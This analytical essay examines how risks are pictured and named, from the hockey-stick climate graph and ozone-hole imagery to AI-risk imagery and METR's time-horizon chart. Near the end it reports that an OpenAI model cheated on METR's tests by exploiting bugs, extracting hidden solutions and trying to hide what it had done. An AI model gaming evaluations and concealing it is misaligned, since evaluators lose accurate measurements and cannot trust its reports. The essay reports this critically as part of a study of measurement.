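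The error band on the graph comes from the variance in temperature that the proxies do not explain. If they explain 75% of the variance, the typical error is half as large as the ordinary variation in temperature (√0.25 = 0.5). If they explain 42%, it is about three quarters as large (√0.58 ≈ 0.76). The band therefore widens further back in time, where fewer proxies are available and they explain less of the variance.

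Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1999), in *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium*, extended the curve back to the year 1000 with only 12 proxies. They found that so few records were especially bad at capturing changes lasting longer than about 80 years, so they widened the uncertainty band again.

One of the 12 proxies, the leading pattern in 28 sets of North American tree rings, mattered far more than the rest because without it the hemisphere's score could not rise above zero. The trees with the most weight in this pattern grew high in the mountains of the western United States, where extra carbon dioxide may have sped up their growth regardless of temperature. Mann and his co-authors tried to remove this effect by adjusting the pattern to match trees farther north. They also warned that more confident conclusions would need a wider network of records.

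| Period | Estimated temperature, compared with the 1902–80 average (°C) |
|---|---|
| 11th and 12th centuries | −0.04 |
| 15th century | −0.19 |
| 19th century | −0.21 |
| 20th century, to 1998 | +0.07 |
| 1166–75, the warmest decade before 1900 | +0.11 |
| 1989–98 | +0.45 |

By these figures, the 20th century as a whole was barely warmer than the 11th and 12th, and the difference was within one standard error. The last decade stood out, and its temperature came from thermometers because the proxy estimates stopped in 1980.

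### The shape and its name

The curve falls slightly for nine centuries, by about 0.02 °C a century, then turns sharply upwards at the right-hand edge. Those nine centuries show what is normal, so even someone who cannot read the scale or has never heard of a proxy can see that the end of the line is unlike the rest.

RealClimate's *Hockey Stick* (2004) credits the name to Jerry Mahlman, a former head of NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. He pictured an ice hockey stick lying flat, with the long shaft as the earlier centuries and the upturned blade as the twentieth. The name describes only the line's shape and, unlike "ozone hole", suggests no danger. Businesses use the same phrase for sales figures they are proud of. The name probably didn't frighten many people, since wording made little difference in experiments on other climate terms.

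The name also suggests a definite outline, though a wide shaded error band surrounded the graph's line for most of its length. Its makers included "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations" in their paper's title. A slide credited to Bradley in UCAR's *Paleoclimate Reconstructions* highlights that title and describes the uncertainties as large.

The graph reached governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for them. In 2001 the panel printed a version in the summary of its third report, the part that officials are most likely to read. Mother Jones' *The Most Controversial Chart in History, Explained* quotes the panel's accompanying claim that the twentieth century's warming was "likely" to have been the largest of any century in a thousand years. The IPCC used "likely" for a chance of 66 to 90 per cent,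 which left considerable room for error. The panel also drew on several other reconstructions, including one that Phil Jones and colleagues made independently in 1998, but few people outside the field could name any of them.

### Why an emblem invites attack

The hockey-stick graph became an emblem, an image that the public takes to stand for a whole scientific case. Mann himself called it "a central icon in the climate wars" in a talk reported in Penn State's *Iconic graph at center of climate debate*. The university's report also credits the 1999 paper with concluding that human activity had warmed the planet, but that paper hardly discusses the cause of recent warming. The 1998 paper did compare temperatures with greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic dust, and concluded that greenhouse gases had become the dominant influence, but this was a separate analysis with its own graph.

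When one graph stands for a whole case, a flaw in the graph can seem to discredit the whole case. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four independent lines of evidence that humans are warming the planet, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and knows all four will reach odds of 10,000 to 1. If one line turns out to be worthless, the odds drop to 1,000 to 1, which is still a probability of 99.9 per cent. But someone who knows only the graph reaches just 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent, and returns to even odds if the graph turns out to be worthless. Anyone who wants to change public opinion therefore has good reason to attack the graph, even if losing it would barely change specialists' confidence.

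Mann made a similar point when defending the graph to Mother Jones. He said scientists could discard every such reconstruction and still know that people are causing climate change, because the case rests on basic physics and thermometer readings. This seems right. A warm Middle Ages would not show that carbon dioxide is harmless, and might even suggest that the climate responds strongly to small disturbances. But it also means that the best-known picture of climate change was not the best evidence for its cause. People who know only the graph will therefore infer too much about the cause from the fact that it withstood criticism, just as they would have if it had been discredited.

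The attacks extended to Mann himself. Members of Congress demanded his data and computer code, and opponents accused him of fraud. In 2024 a Washington jury found that two writers had defamed him by attacking his research, and awarded him $1 from each plus just over $1 million in punitive damages, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. According to Menton, who sides with the writers in *Mann v. Steyn* (2026), the judge later cut the $1 million to $5,000. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (2026) set the amount that Mann must pay the writers for bad-faith misconduct over evidence of his financial losses. Mann denies wrongdoing.

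### McIntyre, McKitrick and the centring of the data

The most serious critics of the graph came from outside climate science. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian mining consultant, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, challenged the data behind the 1998 paper. The following year Mann and colleagues published a correction, admitting that their list of records had included 34 tree-ring series they had not used and omitted two that they had. They said these errors did not affect the results. The curve stayed the same, but the correction included a complete archive of the data and a fuller account of the method, which made the work easier to check.

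McIntyre and McKitrick's best-known criticism, published in 2005, was about how Mann's program condensed groups of tree-ring records into a few patterns. The method it used, principal component analysis, normally begins by centring each record, which means subtracting the record's average over its full length. Mann's program subtracted the average for 1902–80 instead. This favours records whose twentieth-century values differ from their earlier ones.

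For example, two sites might each have tree-ring widths for ten periods, the last two representing the twentieth century. The analysis ranks patterns by their total squared distance from whatever average the program has subtracted. The two records are uncorrelated, so each forms its own pattern.

| Site | Ring widths in ten periods | Squared distance from the full average | Squared distance from the average of the last two periods |
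|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 6.4 | 32 |
| B | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 10 | 10 |

Site B supplies the leading pattern when each site's values are centred on the average of the whole record. Centring the same tree data on the modern average makes site A the leading pattern instead, because subtracting 2 from every value at site A turns eight uneventful periods into large departures from the baseline.

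A record that dropped at the end would gain just as much. Calibration would then turn it upside down if that matched the thermometer readings better, again producing a hockey stick.

McIntyre and McKitrick tested the program on random series that wandered slowly, as tree-ring records tend to do, and the leading pattern often came out shaped like a hockey stick. The physicist Richard Muller had already publicised their work in a 2004 magazine article headed "Global Warming Bombshell". The headline is good evidence for the argument about emblems, because it treated a fault in one step of one reconstruction as damage to the whole case for global warming.

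Readers were still arguing about the random series 17 years later, in the comments under *A Tale of Two Hockey Sticks*, a blog post that Mann signed as mike (2021). One recalled that half of the artificial sticks had pointed downwards. This is no defence, because calibration can flip a pattern. Another said that the artificial sticks were only about a sixteenth of the size of the real one. This is a better objection but not decisive, because the method also rescales patterns before using them.

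A more direct check is to repeat the calculation with ordinary centring. The hockey-stick shape then falls from first to fourth place among the North American tree-ring patterns. Keeping only the first two patterns removes the shape and makes the fifteenth century look much warmer, but keeping five, as a standard selection rule recommends, hardly changes the final curve. Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann published such a recalculation in 2007 and got a curve close to the original.

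The centring was therefore a mistake, but its effect was small if the mountain trees belong in the calculation. The critics' best point is that a reconstruction for a whole hemisphere should not depend so heavily on trees that may have responded to carbon dioxide rather than warmth. Mann and colleagues had disclosed this problem in 1999 and tried to correct for it, but nobody could be sure from 12 proxies that the correction was right.

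Critics also made the good argument about the blade that statistical estimates of this kind tend to shrink past ups and downs, because the proxies capture only part of the variation. A hot year in the thirteenth century will probably look milder in the proxies than it was, while thermometers recorded the full heat of 1998. The climate scientist Hans von Storch argued in 2004 that the method understated past variation, though other researchers disputed how much. The error band covers some of this uncertainty, which is another reason not to read the line alone.

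### The 2006 review

Congress asked for two reviews. One, by three statisticians working for Representative Joe Barton, supported McIntyre and McKitrick on the centring but did not try to establish what past temperatures had been. The other, by a US National Research Council committee chaired by the climate scientist Gerald North, was more useful for that question because it examined the evidence for each period separately.

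| Period | The committee's judgement |
|---|---|
| Since about 1600 | High confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period |
| 900 to 1600 | Less confidence, though it was plausible that those decades were the warmest in a thousand years |
| Before 900 | Very little confidence in any large-scale estimate |

The committee agreed that the centring could bias the shape of a reconstruction and advised against it, but found that it had little effect on the hemisphere's estimated average temperature. The committee had even less confidence in the claims that the 1990s were the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year of the millennium, because proxies are less reliable over short periods.

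Mother Jones calls the committee's report a vindication, and accurately quotes its finding that an array of later evidence supported the basic conclusion. But "vindication" is too generous. The committee's word, "plausible", is weaker than the IPCC's "likely", and the committee had less confidence in about 600 of the graph's thousand years. Those centuries make up most of the flat shaft, and the blade would look much less remarkable without it.

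The committee was cautious about the early centuries, but Mann and his co-authors had already said in their 1999 paper that they could not draw decisive conclusions about the years before 1400. Much of what looked like a retreat in 2006 was in the original text. The main exception was the claim about 1998 and the 1990s, which they had included among their conclusions as "likely".

### Two dozen reconstructions and a new IPCC graph

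The best reply to doubts about 12 proxies was to collect more proxies. Mann told Mother Jones that about two dozen reconstructions now had the same general shape, and called them a "hockey team". They differ in how flat the shaft is. Many reuse some of the same tree rings and ice cores, so they are not independent tests, but it would be hard to attribute the shape of all of them to the way one program centred its data.

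The most important of these reconstructions come from PAGES 2k, an international project on the climate of the last 2,000 years. Its 2013 study had more than 80 authors, according to Mother Jones, and supported the flat shaft for at least 1,400 years. Another study that year, by Shaun Marcott and colleagues, extended the comparison to 11,000 years, though Mann called the evidence for that whole period tentative.

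In 2021 the IPCC again put a temperature reconstruction in the summary of its report. The new graph covers the whole globe instead of one hemisphere, and 2,000 years instead of 1,000. The IPCC had high confidence that the world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period in those 2,000 years. It had only medium confidence that the decade 2011–20 was warmer than the last long warm period, around 6,500 years ago.

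That second comparison has a weakness, because it sets one decade against an average over several centuries, which would hide any unusually hot decade within them. In a comment under the post by mike, a reader defended the report by replying that temperatures will probably stay at least this high for centuries, so the comparison is fair. The reply is reasonable, but it makes a statement about the past depend partly on a forecast. The claim about the speed of warming does not have this problem.

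Better evidence did not quickly replace the emblem. Penn State quotes Mann as saying that dozens of similar reconstructions existed "and still the Hockey Stick remains the iconic graph". His 2021 post was about the new IPCC graph, but its readers went back to discussing the centring used in the old one. An emblem seems to keep people arguing about the evidence that existed when it became famous.

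The dispute supports the argument that emblems attract attack but cannot prove it. Critics concentrated on Mann's graph rather than the similar one by Jones and colleagues, which the IPCC had also used. However, Mann's method was new and contained a mistake, so it would have deserved scrutiny even if the graph had not been famous. The attacks also added to the graph's fame, so fame and hostility probably increased each other.

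### The Keeling curve and the problem of hindsight

The graph's effect on policy is much less clear than its fame. The Kyoto Protocol was written before the graph, so the graph could have affected only whether governments ratified it. The IPCC released its summary with the graph in January 2001, and President George W. Bush rejected the treaty two months later. The European Union ratified it in 2002, but European governments had pressed for emissions cuts before the graph existed. The graph may have helped them keep their voters' support, but the dates alone are not evidence that it did.

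Historians have found a similar problem with another famous climate graph. In 1958 Charles David Keeling began regular measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The "Keeling curve" shows it rising from year to year, with a small seasonal rise and fall. Many histories say that the curve alerted scientists and the public to global warming from about 1960. *Multiplicity and the making of “simple and unambiguous”*, a paper given at a history of science conference in July 2026, argues that these histories get the order wrong.

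According to the paper, most graphs of carbon dioxide in the 1960s and 1970s were not visually striking, and few people would have recognised them without a label. Politicians saw the data, but usually in a form that looked little like today's rising wave. During the 1980s, geochemists who used the measurements to calibrate models of the carbon cycle began to call the various graphs "the Keeling curve". A journalist who wanted to convey certainty and inspire action was then the first to show the trend purely as an icon, without the information that had made the data useful. The curve later appeared on neckties and on a wall of the National Academy of Sciences. On this account, the curve was a product of the concern that people now believe it caused.

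The argument is about the picture, not the measurements. Keeling's measurements could have influenced scientists in the 1960s however anyone plotted them, just as the Antarctic readings may have influenced officials who never saw a map. The hockey stick's history was different, since it became an emblem within about three years of publication. But the Keeling case is a good reason to distrust any account that credits an image with changing opinion before the image became famous.

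There is little direct evidence of how the hockey stick affected public opinion. According to Mother Jones, Mann says he often hears a gasp when he shows audiences a temperature graph. But that graph joins Marcott's reconstruction to projections for 2100, so the audience may be gasping at the projections rather than the past temperatures. People who attend a climate scientist's talk are also likely to be concerned already. Mother Jones also says the attacks sowed plenty of doubt among the public, but it gives no figures.

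Both effects could be real. *Visualizing Climate Change*, another paper from the 2026 conference, examines how the statistics behind the hockey-stick graph made some people suspicious, while others celebrated a picture that anyone could understand. Suppose the graph made 10 per cent of people more worried about the climate and 8 per cent more distrustful of climate scientists. Average concern in a survey might then barely change, although the graph had shifted the views of nearly a fifth of the public.

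## When it is honest to make a measurement vivid

Whoever draws a graph of a hazard has to decide how striking to make it. The case for a striking one goes roughly like this:

1. People pay too little attention to hazards that they know only from figures.
2. A vivid display corrects this.
3. It is permissible to help people see a danger at its true size, and it may be a duty for anyone whose job is to warn the public.

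A plain display can mislead too. If officials publish a serious finding in a table that nobody reads, most people will go on believing that nothing is wrong.

The first premise has good support where the chance of harm on any one occasion is tiny. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cites a study in which 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of being killed were 0.00000025 per trip. Over two trips a day for 55 years, that chance adds up to about 1 per cent, which few people would ignore. But the premise is not true of every hazard, since people in Oregon overestimated deaths from tornadoes. Anyone who relies on it needs separate evidence that the public underrates the danger in question.

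Vivid messages have a small average effect, but the second premise has a bigger problem. A display that makes people more concerned corrects their view only if they were not concerned enough before and the display does not make them too concerned.

### Paying to avoid a shock

Sunstein, a legal scholar, uses "probability neglect" to mean the tendency to think about how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is, especially when the outcome arouses strong feelings. It differs from availability, which makes an event seem more probable.

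His clearest evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment. When the risk was losing $20, the median offer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance. When the risk was a painful but not dangerous electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one should be worth roughly 10 cents, so they offered about 70 times too much.

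Sunstein then asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He varied the size of the risk and told some of the students that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The table gives the average offers.

| Cancer risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
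| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer by 173 per cent with the plain description and by 81 per cent with the gruesome one. Sunstein calls this suggestive, since the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The difference looks even weaker in dollars, because the higher risk added $123 to the plain offers and $108 to the gruesome ones. The percentages differ mainly because the gruesome description had already raised the average offer at the lower risk. Even students who read the plain version offered less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk. People seem to be bad at weighing small probabilities with or without a frightening description.

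The shock experiment is better evidence for the main objection to vivid displays, that their vividness does not reflect the size of the risk. If a frightening outcome causes nearly as much concern at a 1 per cent chance as at 99 per cent, a campaigner can use the same kind of picture for a negligible danger as for a grave one and get much the same response.

Printing the odds beside the picture may help less than we'd hope. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared reactions to nuclear waste, which outrages people, and radon, which does not. Outrage affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Even after the researchers explained how the risks compared with normal levels, outrage had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

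Sunstein nevertheless advises governments to draw attention to the worst case rather than to statistics when they want people to take a genuine danger seriously. This may well work, but the advice depends heavily on the danger being genuine. Viewers cannot tell from a picture how large the danger is, even if the official who chose it does know.

### Tufte's lie factor

For graphs, at least, there is a way to check the picture against the data. Edward Tufte, who writes about the design of graphics, proposed the lie factor in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983):

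lie factor = size of effect shown in the graphic ÷ size of effect in the data

Both effects are proportional changes, and an accurate graphic scores 1. Suppose ozone falls from 300 to 200 Dobson units (DU), and a bar chart shows this on an axis that starts at 150 DU. The bars are then 150 and 50 units high.

effect in the data = (300 − 200) ÷ 300 = 1/3

effect shown = (150 − 50) ÷ 150 = 2/3

lie factor = 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2

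For any bar chart of this kind, the factor equals the first value divided by the difference between that value and the start of the axis. Starting the axis at 200 DU would raise the factor to 3 and make the second bar disappear, as if no ozone remained.

The formula needs a scale with a meaningful zero. A rise from 14 to 15 °C is an increase of 7 per cent in Celsius, 3 per cent in Fahrenheit and 0.35 per cent in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Even a bar chart in kelvins could score a perfect 1 and still make the cooling of an ice age almost invisible.

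Which quantity the viewer cares about also matters. The same fall in ozone could more than quadruple the strength of some ultraviolet light that ozone strongly absorbs, so even the chart that doubles the loss gives little idea of how much this light increases.

The formula is even less able to measure the effects of colour and thresholds. A map that changes from white to black at 220 DU exaggerates small differences around that line, but the colour change has no obvious percentage to put into the formula. Repainting a blue hole red may make it more alarming without changing any length or area. A photograph of someone with skin cancer has no lie factor because it does not represent a quantity.

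### Schneider's double ethical bind

Even an accurate graph leaves out most of what its maker knows, and a television interview leaves out more. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider called the resulting problem a "double ethical bind". His best-known statement of it appeared in *Discover* in October 1989. He later reprinted the whole passage in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, to correct a misquotation (Schneider, 1996).

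Schneider first says that scientists must tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But he adds that they are also human beings who want a better world, which in this case means reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. He says this takes public support, which requires a lot of media coverage, so scientists have to offer "scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements, and make little mention of any doubts". He says no formula can resolve this conflict and each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

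Critics usually quoted the part about scary scenarios and left out the last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind". In *APS News* in March 1996, the economist Julian Simon attributed to Schneider a sentence he had never said: "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to press, but Schneider objected that even the version Simon then called correct took his words out of context.

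Restoring the missing lines did not satisfy everyone. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reads the full passage as an attack on sound bites, but a commenter under Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) thought it still seemed to support unethical behaviour. An earlier editorial by Schneider suggests that he did not want more exaggeration. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (1988), he complained that television had covered that summer's heat and drought with dramatic pictures of ruined crops and burning forests and very little science. He worried that climate scientists would lose public interest and credibility if the next summer was cold and wet.

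His critics were partly right. The editorial calls the choices between effectiveness and honesty "uneasy trade-offs", which implies that a scientist might give up a little honesty if the effect were large enough. It would have been better to distinguish leaving out detail from leaving a false impression. Nobody can fit every caveat into twenty seconds, but a speaker can usually avoid implying that one hot summer proves a trend.

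Schneider's own answer was close to this. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by articles and books where interested readers could find the caveats. He also wanted scientists to be open about their values and to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while deciding what to do is a value choice.

James Hansen used the metaphor of loaded dice for the summer of 1988. Each summer is a roll of a die, and greenhouse gases replace some of its cold faces with warm ones. Suppose the die has 120 faces, of which 40 used to mean a hot summer and 60 now do. A hot summer is then 1.5 times as likely with the loaded die, so one hot summer should move someone from even odds to only 60 per cent confidence that the die is loaded. Five in a row would bring that person to about 88 per cent (1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 to 1), if each roll is independent.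 The metaphor is vivid, but people can also use it to work out how little they can learn from one summer, which they can't do with a picture of a burning forest.

### When frightening messages work

Alarm is unpleasant and does little good unless people can act on it, so the claim that a vivid warning may be a duty is most convincing when people have a remedy.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples, totalling about 27,000 people, to compare groups who received frightening messages with comparison groups. The frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they assured people that the recommended step was within their ability or would help, and when the step was needed only once, as with a vaccination. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages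 backfired.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of assurance separately in 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. Messages that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that did not say whether it works. Telling people they could carry it out made no clear difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without).

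This result is tentative because it comes largely from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy had an effect of 0.23, no smaller than that of messages that said nothing about it. This is odd if confidence in the remedy is what matters, though only 17 comparisons tested such messages. The two analyses also share an author and many of the same experiments, so the second is not an independent check on the first. About 80 per cent of the messages in the later analysis concerned health. The 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics had an average effect of only 0.06, which suggests that pictures of the ozone layer may have little effect.

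People's intentions may also differ from their actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

In these experiments, a message succeeds if people move towards what it recommends, whether or not they understand the risk accurately. Adding a remedy to a frightening picture makes it more useful but no more truthful. The remedy must also address the right problem, and people who blame the ozone hole for global warming may choose the wrong remedy.

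### Penguins and the Antarctic hole

An accurate picture of a real danger, even one that comes with a remedy, can still direct attention to the wrong place. Debora MacKenzie made this complaint in *New Scientist* on 3 September 1987, in a review of the documentary *The Hole in the Sky*, which aired on British television that day.

MacKenzie accepted that the hole existed and that human activity might have caused it. But she wrote that the role of CFCs in depleting ozone over most of the globe was "much better observed and understood" than the hole, which might have nothing to do with CFCs. Because the coming treaty was about CFCs, she thought it a pity to start with the hole, except as "a wonderful excuse for penguin shots", and she thought the penguins distracted viewers from the worldwide danger. She believed governments already knew enough to agree on an ambitious treaty without the Antarctic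 measurements, and that the unexpected hole was a reason for more caution.

She was right that the chemistry of worldwide ozone loss was better understood. Her claim that the loss was also "better observed" is harder to defend, because scientists had not yet established a clear loss outside Antarctica. The only large loss anyone had measured was in Antarctica, which is a fair reason to begin a film with those readings.

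It is fairer to judge her complaint by what was known when she made it, even though within a month scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the Antarctic ozone. A careful person in early September might have put the chance that CFCs caused the hole at 60 per cent, which left a 40 per cent chance that viewers would later learn the hole was natural. If they had, many of them would probably have stopped worrying about CFCs altogether, even though the case against CFCs elsewhere had not changed. Robert Watson kept the hole out of the official argument for the treaty for much the same reason.

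A film could have met most of this objection by opening with the ozone hole and then saying plainly that nobody had proved its cause and that the case for a treaty did not depend on it. The penguins are harder to excuse, because they suggested that wildlife was the main victim, when the main argument for controls was about skin cancer in people.

### Tests for a picture of a risk

Anyone who sees a striking picture of a risk can ask some questions about it. The second is the quickest to answer because it requires no data.

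1. What quantity does the picture represent? If there is no scale and no figure, it may show what the harm looks like, but not how much of it there is.
2. How would the picture look if the risk were ten times smaller? A bar chart would change, but a photograph of a flooded street could be exactly the same, so the viewer has to find the size of the risk somewhere else.
3. Would another reasonable baseline, colour scale, threshold or starting year give the same impression? The recent October readings at Halley Bay fall below the station's old range however one draws the axis.
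4. How likely is the outcome, over what period and for how many people? A 1 in 500,000 chance of death is tiny for one person, but in a country of 200 million it means about 400 deaths.
5. How much of the case would survive if the picture turned out to be wrong? For the hockey-stick graph and human-caused warming, the answer was nearly all of it.
6. Does the proposed remedy work, and is its cost in proportion to the risk?
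7. Could the maker explain every choice to the audience without embarrassment? A scientist who draws the edge of the ozone hole at 220 DU because ozone changes steeply there can say so in the caption. Someone who picked the line that made the hole look biggest would probably rather not.

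## What AI risk has and lacks in images and names

Most news pictures of AI do not represent a measurement. Nobody can photograph software, so editors have long used stock pictures of humanoid robots, glowing brains and metal hands reaching for human ones. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had cheated on its tests, but its picture of the company's logo on a phone showed nothing about the test results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* used a picture it had generated with AI.

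### Robots, a monster and some names

Better Images of AI offers editors free alternatives to stock pictures of robots, which the project says hide the people who build and use AI and make the technology seem more human than it is. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argued that films and pictures mostly portray AI as white, which could leave people of colour out of the imagined future. Both criticisms rest mainly on what the pictures contain. The pictures may not change what readers believe, just as brain scans did not reliably make scientific claims more convincing.

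The robot image also misrepresents the specific risk of losing control of AI, because it suggests that the danger needs a body and that people would see it coming. The systems that caused alarm in 2026 were programs running on servers.

AI risk still readily brings robots to mind. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added, "People relate to that". The killer robot is a bridging metaphor in Sheldon Ungar's sense, and it was familiar decades before anyone built an AI system that warranted concern.

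But the ozone metaphor took only the image of a failing shield from films, and the skin cancer was real. With AI, the harm people picture also comes from films, so a warning is easy to dismiss as science fiction. The political scientist Emma Hoes, who has run experiments on AI-risk messages, called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" in a post that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes in a somewhat annoyed tone.

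People who work on AI have a picture of their own, the shoggoth. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction of the 1930s, shoggoths are shapeless slaves that rebel against their makers. A drawing that spread on Twitter from December 2022 shows one holding up a smiling mask. The monster stands for a language model trained on a vast amount of text, and the mask stands for the further training that makes it polite. The drawing makes a real point, that an observer can learn little about the rest of a model from its politeness. However, it contains no quantity, and few people outside the field know what a shoggoth is.

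The names have different weaknesses. "Superintelligence" refers to an ability far beyond a human's but not to any harm, so people who aren't worried can use it comfortably. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, but he signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with technology companies in September 2026, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported. "Rogue AI" is closer to "ozone hole" because it is short and signals that something is wrong. It also suggests a servant turning on its master, which may be the wrong explanation. "Recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own more capable successors, names a hazard that many specialists take very seriously but would mean little to most newspaper readers.

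### METR's time-horizon chart

The most famous chart of an AI measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled human. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. It adds, with slight exaggeration, that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

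Before this chart, nobody could draw a long trend in AI progress, because models reached top marks on each test within a few years and scores on the next test were not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, from ones that take a person a second to ones that can take an expert eight hours. METR placed them all on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do each task.

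METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person would need for the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner than a person would.

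Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's familiar version of the chart has a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling makes a straight line. On an ordinary scale 18 cm high with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-4 would be a millimetre from the bottom, and the line would look much like a hockey stick.

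### The newest points are the weakest

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The fifth column gives the upper bound of each 95 per cent confidence interval divided by the lower bound.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (hours) | Interval (hours) | Top ÷ bottom | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 3.9 | 49 |
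| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 4.1 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 11.4 | 70 |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled between the last two models, but the 80 per cent horizon rose by only four minutes. A reporter could accurately write either that AI had become twice as capable in two months or that it was hardly more reliable.

The uncertainty grew because there were fewer and fewer tasks that the models failed. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less. In January METR (2026) released a larger set with 31 long tasks, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take.

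A few results on long tasks can change the horizon a lot. The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that *b* is about 0.6. At that slope, raising a model's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50 to 60 per cent would raise its horizon from 12 hours to nearly 24 (1.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 2). Three more successes among 31 tasks would raise the success rate by about that much. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, asked people to believe the staff when they called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

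In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same set-up. The Decoder describes the model exploiting bugs in the test, extracting hidden solutions and then trying to hide what it had done. According to R&D World, the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts to cheat.

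| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the top of that interval is more than five years of work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that leaving out the attempts that involved cheating also discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. For anyone worried about losing control of AI, the cheating was probably more important than the horizon, but the chart can show it only as a doubtful point.

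METR's chart is least certain at its most recent points, which are the ones people find alarming, whereas the hockey-stick temperature graph was least certain at its oldest. Nobody should therefore infer much from the latest point, though it is usually the one in the news. This uncertainty doesn't cast doubt on the overall rise, since even the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 80 times GPT-4's time horizon.

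### Checkable tasks and real work

In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. But most of the human times in the new set are also estimates, so the longest horizons still depend partly on guesses about how long people would take.

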